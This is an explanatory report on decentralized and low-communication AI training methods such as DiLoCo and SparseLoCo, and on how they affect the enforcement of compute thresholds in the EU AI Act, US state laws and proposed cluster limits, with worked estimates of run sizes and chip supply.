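# Decentralized AI training and the enforcement of compute thresholds

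## What is decentralized training, and why do AI rules count computing power?

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers that sit in separate places and exchange data over links much slower than those inside a data center. The computers might fill a few data centers owned by one company, or they might be hundreds of machines owned by people who have never met. This matters to governments because several AI laws and proposals identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. This approach, known as compute governance, is easiest to enforce when the computation happens in a few large data centers full of specialized chips.

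Decentralized training defeats a compute threshold only if the training works technically, someone can gather enough chips for it, and the regulator fails to notice. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make the others much more likely, though public discussion tends to treat them as a single question.

### What happens during training

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. A chip takes a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, runs it through the model, and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. The chip then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which lists the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The software applies those changes and moves on to the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times.

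Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers use thousands. They usually divide the work through data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes as training several copies of the model at once, each on its own portion of the data. Each copy, or replica, computes a gradient from its portion. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same change, so they are identical at the start of the next step. Without the averaging, they would diverge, and the developer would end up with several mediocre models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

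The averaging is what normally ties the chips to one building. Take a model with 10 billion parameters. Its gradient has 10 billion entries, which at two bytes each comes to 20 gigabytes, and every replica has to send that out at every step. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) the transfer takes 1.6 seconds. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second it takes about 27 minutes. Suppose the run uses 4 million tokens per step and a trillion tokens in all. That makes 250,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take under five days on the fast link and nearly 13 years on the slow one. (This is a crude sum. Averaging takes more than one transfer, and real systems send data while they compute. But no amount of tidying up closes a thousandfold gap.)

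When a replica of a large model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers split it among several chips, which also have to exchange intermediate results within every step. This communication is even more sensitive to delay.

Newer algorithms let replicas work alone for long stretches between exchanges. According to Kryś and colleagues, this often cuts the traffic between them by as much as a factor of 500. This is why people now take training over ordinary internet connections seriously.

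### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues wrote their paper, in July 2025, partly because policy discussions kept conflating two quite different arrangements.

In multi-site training, one organization controls all the sites, and it usually spreads training across them to get enough electricity. The largest runs at the time already drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use, and were projected to need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to find in one place, but several smaller data centers in different regions can each draw on their local supply. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5, though neither company had disclosed how far apart the sites were.

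In multi-party training, many independent owners contribute the hardware, and the data usually travels over the public internet. The people behind these projects mostly want an alternative to models that a few large companies control. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained using chips on different continents.

The paper calls multi-site training "distributed" and multi-party training "decentralised". Its definition of the second requires community-provided computers and no central coordinating entity, but the paper acknowledges that no training protocol had become fully decentralized. "Multi-party" depends only on who owns the hardware, which is an easier test to apply. Ownership is also close to what a regulator cares about first, because a multi-site run has one identifiable company behind it, while a multi-party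 run may have no organizer who can answer for the whole run.

Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes widely used estimates of AI computation, uses "decentralized" for both arrangements, as does much of the press. A forecast that decentralized training could reach an enormous size may therefore be about a company linking its own data centers with fiber-optic cable, in which case it is not evidence about training by volunteers.

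### Counting the computation

All these rules measure computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training computation to the distance a car has traveled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week.

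For a language model there is a simple rule for estimating the total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Working backwards to get the gradient takes about twice as much, so 4 more. (For models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, N is the number in use.)

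A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, comes out at

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A hundred Nvidia H100s (a later chip than the A100 and about three times as fast) could do that in a week at full rated speed, or in two weeks at half speed, which is closer to the speed of real training runs. That much computation is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens.

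The formula does not depend on where training happens. Splitting the trillion tokens among fifty replicas in fifty cities does not change N or D, so C stays the same.

### Why regulators count it

The US government had already adopted a computation threshold when Heim and Koessler set out the full case for one in 2024. Part of their case is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, whereas a regulator can't test what a model can do until it exists. The amount of computation is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

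Computing power also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and its prediction error. Lower error tends to go with more ability, though this link is weaker. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, where early models scored close to zero on arithmetic and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also exempts small developers. When the US Commerce Department drafted reporting rules in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the limits.

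Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game as a measure, since a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. This is a fair reply to the worry that companies will shrink their training runs to stay below the threshold, but it doesn't address developers who perform the full amount of computation at unmonitored sites.

Compute governance also relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are conspicuous in large numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of computing capacity are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as big. Decentralized training mainly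 affects this part of the case for counting compute, because spreading chips across many sites can make them harder to detect but doesn't change the link between computation and capability.

Some objections to compute thresholds are unrelated to where training takes place. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so developers can train increasingly capable models while staying just below a fixed threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds may become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy for risk, and propose using it only as a first filter that triggers notification and testing. The test results would then determine which precautions a developer must take.

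They also wanted to count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, arguing that later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. EU lawmakers chose to count everything up to deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. That looks like the better choice now that developers use far more computing power in the later stages than they did in 2024.

### Two kinds of threshold

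A training threshold applies to a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP. A cluster threshold applies to a group of connected chips once their combined speed in FLOP/s passes a set level, whatever the owner does with them.

| Rule | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Training thresholds** | | |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
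| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Signed December 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Ended January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Proposal |
| **Cluster thresholds** | | |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, links over 100 Gbit/s | Ended January 2025 |
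| US Commerce Department draft | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | Proposal, September 2024 |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

The EU threshold carries the most developed set of duties. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

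These provisions have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note current to October 2026. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act mostly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records no rollback of anything already in force, and the 10²⁵ threshold had been in force for almost a year.

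Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), set both kinds of threshold for the United States, but President Trump revoked it on entering office in January 2025. It had required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), and owners of large clusters to report their clusters' locations and computing power. The Commerce Department's draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) is the source of the often-quoted link speed of 300 Gbit/s; the order itself specified 100. The draft also dropped the order's condition that the machines share a single data center. The revocation removed the instructions the department was acting on when it wrote the draft.

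The remaining American rules are state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither American cluster threshold in the table is legally binding today.

The proposed cluster thresholds differ enormously in scale. A threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, propose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Owners would have to register anything larger and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ and twenty years to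 reach 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues therefore reason that capping the speed of unmonitored hardware also limits how much training anyone can finish on it in a reasonable time, provided that people cannot join many small groups of chips together.

The reach of a compute rule therefore depends heavily on what counts as one cluster. Under Executive Order 14110, two halls of 60,000 H100s each in neighboring states would have been two clusters, both too small to report. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owners have networked them to perform workloads together. The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so as written it covers a training run over home internet connections.

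## How can a model be trained over slow internet connections?

A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, to show how badly ordinary data parallelism would fare over such links. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At every update, each replica would have to send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter:

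2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Engineers can train a model over slow connections by exchanging data less often, shrinking each message, or keeping the chips working while the data travels. Most current systems do all three to some degree.

### Synchronizing less often

The starting point for most of this work is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. They adapted it from federated averaging, an older technique in which separate machines train on their own data and periodically average the results. One round goes like this:

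1. Every replica starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training algorithm. These are the inner steps.
3. Replica r subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ. This is the only step that uses the slow links.
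5. Each replica applies the same outer update to the old parameters: m ← βm + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).
6. All the replicas now hold identical parameters again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer update also adds momentum, m, which is a fading total of the changes from earlier rounds. If those changes also lowered the parameter, its new value will be somewhat below 0.92. α sets the size of the update, and β sets how slowly the earlier changes fade. Momentum matters a good deal in practice. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), removing it raised the model's loss, or prediction error, from 2.76 to 2.87.

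In the original experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters on a standard collection of web text. They first trained it conventionally for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight workers. Each worker trained its copy for another 64,000 steps and synchronized with the others every 500 steps. To make the test harder, they sorted the text by content so that each worker saw a different kind of text.

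The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Conventional training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

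A 150-million-parameter model is tiny, and later tests on bigger models mostly used shorter intervals between synchronizations. Even if a 500-fold cut in communication applied fully to DeepSeek-V3, the transfers would still take about ten years.

### Sending less each time

The simplest way to shrink a message is to round the numbers in it. Using 4 bits per number instead of 32 makes the message eight times smaller and barely affects the model's performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper on a later version of DiLoCo, includes a test on a 2-billion-parameter model. Compared with 16-bit messages, 4-bit messages raised the loss by 0.09% and 2-bit messages raised it by 32%.

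Replicas can also send only the largest entries of the pseudo-gradient, a technique called top-k sparsification. But if a parameter needs many small changes in the same direction, those changes may never be large enough to send. Error feedback fixes this by having each replica store what it didn't send and add it to the next round's changes, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

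Sarfi and colleagues found that adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly even with error feedback, as long as they kept the outer momentum. Their algorithm, SparseLoCo, drops the momentum and lets the record of unsent changes do its job, since that is also a fading total of past changes. Each replica r keeps this record, eᵣ, and after its inner steps does the following:

- It adds the new changes to the old leftovers: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ
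- It picks out the largest entries and rounds them: Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ))
- It sends Δ̂ᵣ and removes it from the record: eᵣ ← eᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ
- It applies the average of everyone's messages: θ ← θ − α × average(Δ̂ᵣ)

Q is the rounding function, and β is 0.95, so leftovers lose 5% of their weight each round. Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, which synchronized every 15 steps under DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. The totals below are the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

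| Method | Message size | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of entries | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo gets away with 2-bit values, probably because error feedback also recovers what the rounding loses.

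Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Their software divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends the 64 largest from each. Every entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096), so most of the message consists of addresses. Compared with sending all the entries at 32 bits, the saving is

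(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The replicas synchronized every 30 steps. With these settings, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would fall to a little over a year.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed message for 72 billion parameters is almost 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. An exchange could take 70 seconds if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated.

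SparseLoCo also requires each replica to download more as the number of replicas grows. Different replicas pick different entries, so in Covenant-72B each one downloaded every selected message and did the averaging itself. This takes little bandwidth with 20 replicas, but with about 150, each would download as much per round as one uncompressed pseudo-gradient. A larger network would need a server to combine the messages first.

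### Training while the data travels

In plain DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that avoids most of this waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model's layers into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, it synchronizes the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. This spreads out the traffic without reducing the total. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, peak traffic falls by a factor of eight.

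The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends this slightly outdated version with its own current one. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but Douillard and colleagues advise a delay of at most 5 steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

They combined these techniques with 4-bit messages and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Their method exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism, and reached the same loss. They estimate that training over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism and under 9 hours with their method. The minimum, if communication were instant, would be 6.75 hours. These tests used only two replicas.

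The fragments are essential to the overlap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without them on 1.5-billion-parameter models. Training became unstable and broke down within about 900 steps, and at low bandwidth the overlap saved hardly any time. The timings from INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model trained across continents, illustrate why the saving was small. Its replicas took about 38 minutes to run 100 steps and then 8 minutes to synchronize. An overlap of five steps would last just under 2 minutes and hide less than a quarter of that wait. If the model were split into a dozen fragments, each would take around 40 seconds to synchronize and would fit within the five steps.

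In Streaming DiLoCo, every replica still waits for the slowest one, and a broken replica can stop the whole run. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that dependence. The replicas send their fragments to a central program, which merges them once a minimum number of replicas have sent theirs. The minimum can be one, though the program waits a little longer for others when it has time to spare. The program gives more weight to replicas that have processed more data. If a replica fails, the others continue, and when it restarts it copies the current parameters from a working replica.

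*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's best-known figures for the system, which are partly simulated. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed links of 0.84 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s. A second simulation covered 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the whole system. Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. The 27% is a weak baseline, however, because it assumes a system that can't continue with fewer chips. According to the full paper, a conventional system that can continue reaches 58%.

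In real training runs, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it did with conventional synchronization on the same links. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much faster connections. The run does show that the method works between data centers hundreds of miles apart, but the links were 30 to 80 times faster than a home connection, and each replica ran on a whole cluster.

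### Dividing up the model, or the task

All the methods so far require each replica to have enough memory for the entire model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,100 gigabytes to hold the parameters and the training algorithm's running records, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips.

Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part by splitting the model so that each node holds only a few layers. A node receives the intermediate results for a piece of text from the previous node, runs them through its layers, and passes the output on. Error signals later travel back along the same chain. SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this over the internet and reroutes work when a node drops out.

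Epoch AI's review describes a useful property of this arrangement called the square-cube law. If the model's layers are n numbers wide, a node passes on n numbers for each token, but multiplying them by an n × n table of parameters takes n² multiplications. Going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 doubles the numbers sent and quadruples the multiplications, from about 17 million to 67 million. So the wider the model, the more computing each node does for every byte it sends, and the less a slow connection delays training.

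The amount of data is still large, because the nodes have to pass on results for every token. In a model with a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, each token's message is 16 kilobytes, and a 60 Mbit/s link can carry about 460 of those per second. One chain of nodes would need roughly 70 years to process a trillion tokens in the forward pass alone. Protocol Models, a method from the startup Pluralis Research, restricts the intermediate results to a much smaller set of possible values, so nodes can send them using up to 100 times less data. That would cut the 70 years to about eight months, and a network can run many chains at once. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

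Reinforcement learning also suits slow links, because most of the computation can run on nodes that never exchange gradients. Developers use it after the main training run to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, and the nodes that do it download the current model and send back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes.

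Downloading a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 17 minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Asynchronous reinforcement learning works around this delay by letting nodes generate answers with an older version of the model, often two to five steps out of date, while the new one downloads. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which the nodes generating answers did four times as much computing as those updating the model. However, INTELLECT-2 started from a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained.

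### What extra replicas cost

Replicas that train separately drift apart, and some of their work cancels out when their changes are averaged. Google's team found that in Decoupled DiLoCo the replicas' pseudo-gradients, the changes each makes during its own training, point in almost unrelated directions. The average of R such changes is smaller than each of them by a factor of about √R, which is just under 3 for 8 replicas and 100 for 10,000. Scaling up the outer update can make up for the smaller size, but it doesn't restore the information the replicas would have gained by working from each other's progress.

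Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models on a fixed number of tokens with one, two, four and eight replicas to measure how much quality declined. With eight replicas, the final loss was 3.9% higher than under conventional training for a 35-million-parameter model and 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one replica to eight lowers quality as much as a 1.5-fold reduction in computation. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 replicas (about 8^4.4) would need about 6 times (1.5^4.4) as much computation as a centralized run of the same quality.

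No one has tested this extrapolation, which extends a trend measured between one and eight replicas to a thousand times as many. The closest evidence comes from the original 2023 experiments, which used up to 64 replicas but trained each for the same number of steps, so total computation grew with the number of replicas. Going from 8 replicas to 64 took eight times the computation and lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

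The gap narrows as models grow, which is a reason to expect a smaller penalty, but it may not keep narrowing. With four replicas, it fell from 2% at 35 million parameters to about 0.3% at 2.4 billion, and was still about 0.3% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues tuned the settings less carefully for the largest models, which may partly explain why the gap stopped falling. Better algorithms could reduce the penalty more. The 1.5-fold figure applies to plain DiLoCo, and in Sarfi and colleagues' small test with eight replicas, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training.

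A network of 10,000 nodes can also use fewer than 10,000 replicas of the model. If each group of 100 nodes shared one copy, there would be only 100 replicas, and the penalty would be about 2.5-fold under Epoch AI's rule. The nodes in each group would then have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

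## How large are decentralized runs, and how far can they grow?

The largest publicly known multi-party training run is Covenant-72B, which finished in March 2026 after about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, used roughly a thousand times as much compute. In December 2025, Epoch concluded that training over the internet could work at frontier scale, but that organizers of such runs were unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The gap between decentralized and frontier runs appears to have widened in the year since.

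### The main runs

Most of the token counts and all the scores below come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran the same tests on the finished models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP totals follow from C = 6 × N × D.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes (112 H100s) | MMLU 32.7% |
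| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | MMLU 24.2% |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 nodes | Reinforcement learning on an existing model |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in all, 16.9 per round on average | MMLU 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | Stopped after two days |

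Consilience did no better on MMLU than guessing. Its developer, the startup Nous Research, describes the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as proof that training over the internet works at that size. It also announces a move "from provability to performance", starting with small experiments and the fine-tuning of an existing model. Epoch AI puts the largest runs before Covenant-72B at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would make Consilience larger than Covenant-72B, but the token count in the table gives only half that much compute for Consilience.

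INTELLECT-3 is missing from the table because Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized setting. It was a larger reinforcement learning run than INTELLECT-2, so the company's largest run of this kind was not decentralized.

### Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware, so its organizers needed a way to deal with people who sent in useless or copied work. Their software, Gauntlet, runs a validator that applies a participant's pseudo-gradient to the model and measures how much the prediction error falls on a small sample of text. The validator also compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on text assigned to nobody in particular. Someone who did the assigned work should improve the model more on the assigned text, so a participant whose pseudo-gradient helps more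 on the other text gets a negative score.

Each round, the validator chose up to 20 of the best contributions, and the Bittensor blockchain handled the rewards. Participants joined and left freely. On average, 24.4 submitted work each round and 16.9 had it accepted. Each 20 minutes of computation was followed by a 70-second exchange, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

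Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. The result is less impressive given that Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the Covenant team had newer data, including a final phase rich in instructions, code and mathematics. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained conventionally on 1.4 trillion tokens, is closer to Covenant-72B in the computation used. Covenant-72B beat it on three of seven tests and lost on four. This is decent evidence that training over slow links did not ruin the model, though Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes complicate the comparison. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

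Open participation was also expensive. Contributors needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. If each brought the minimum, the 16.9 contributors in an average round supplied about 135 chips. Participation was lower than the team had planned, so they had to extend the training schedule to reach their token target.

The published settings give a rough idea of how fast this network was. Each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, for 30 steps per round:

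192 × 2,048 × 30 × 16.9 ≈ 200 million tokens per round

1.1 trillion ÷ 200 million ≈ 5,500 rounds, or about 81 days

4.8 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 81 days ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Epoch AI gives a much higher figure, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. That would make Templar about 300 times slower than a frontier data center, which Epoch AI puts at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The lower figure would make it more than 4,000 times slower.

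### Why Orion-100B was only a systems test

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and its developer, Macrocosmos, calls it the largest pre-training run ever conducted over the open internet. But it processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s at full speed could do that in half a day. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. Cruz calls the run a "system-viability proof" and does not claim that it produced a useful model.

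The Macrocosmos run went well as a test of the system. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages, each on a single A100, and ran three copies of every stage. The 48 chips were in five data centers across the United States, with typical connections of around 1 Gbit/s. While training, they ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached side by side. Because nobody has to hold the whole model, a participant needs only one chip, at about $1.25 an hour.

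The network processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a modest training run of 2 trillion tokens would take seven years. Macrocosmos had not yet tested the setup with untrusted participants or a mix of different chips, and lists both as future work.

### How much larger could the models get?

Epoch AI is optimistic about the technical feasibility of larger runs because the INTELLECT-1 run did little to save bandwidth beyond synchronizing every 100 steps and rounding its messages to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the size of the messages, and sending only a quarter of the entries would cut it by another factor of four. The same connections could then support a model eight times larger.

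An eightfold larger model allows far more than eight times the computation. Under the usual rule of thumb, developers increase the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters. Computation depends on the two multiplied together, so it grows with the square of model size, and 8² is 64. INTELLECT-1's chips also sat idle for several minutes in every round. By sending data during training, the organizers could have doubled the size of the model again, which allows another fourfold increase in computation. Epoch AI does not multiply the two gains together, but the product would be

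6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or a model with 160 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens. That is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

Nobody has tried all these methods together at such a size, and memory is a constraint as well as bandwidth. A 160-billion-parameter model would need about 1,800 gigabytes of memory for its parameters and training records. Eight B200s have roughly 1,500, so even Covenant-72B's participants would have needed more chips or a way to store some of the data elsewhere.

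Covenant-72B is a partial check on this reasoning. It has 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, close to the predicted eightfold increase. But its training used only 8 times as much computation, because the number of tokens barely changed. To keep INTELLECT-1's ratio of tokens to parameters, the organizers would have needed 7.2 trillion tokens, which would have taken the same participants almost a year and a half. They had enough bandwidth for a much longer run, but too few chips to finish it in a reasonable time.

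### Where would the chips come from?

Epoch AI found that the largest multi-party runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI's figure is five and a half years, or the middle of 2031.

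Whether the growth can last that long depends on the supply of chips. Epoch AI considers three comparisons, the most generous of which is with the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers each hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the total, so if even a small share of the chips elsewhere were idle, together they could match one of these data centers. But the owners would have to make those chips available, and the institute expects decentralized projects to reach only a fraction of the stock.

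A second comparison is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about the scale of GPT-4.

Folding@home's speed doesn't carry over directly to AI training. Each home computer could finish its piece of work alone, but machines training one model have to keep combining their results. Most home computers also lack the memory for a full copy of a large model, and splitting the model among them would require exchanging data for every token over connections much slower than those in the Orion test. Even with enough memory and bandwidth, Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as a data center to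 reach the same quality. The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center.

However, home graphics cards have improved a great deal since Folding@home's peak in 2020, and recent ones run the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training faster than the arithmetic that scientific simulations usually need. A network with the same number of volunteers today could have much more raw speed. The estimate is useful for its order of magnitude at best.

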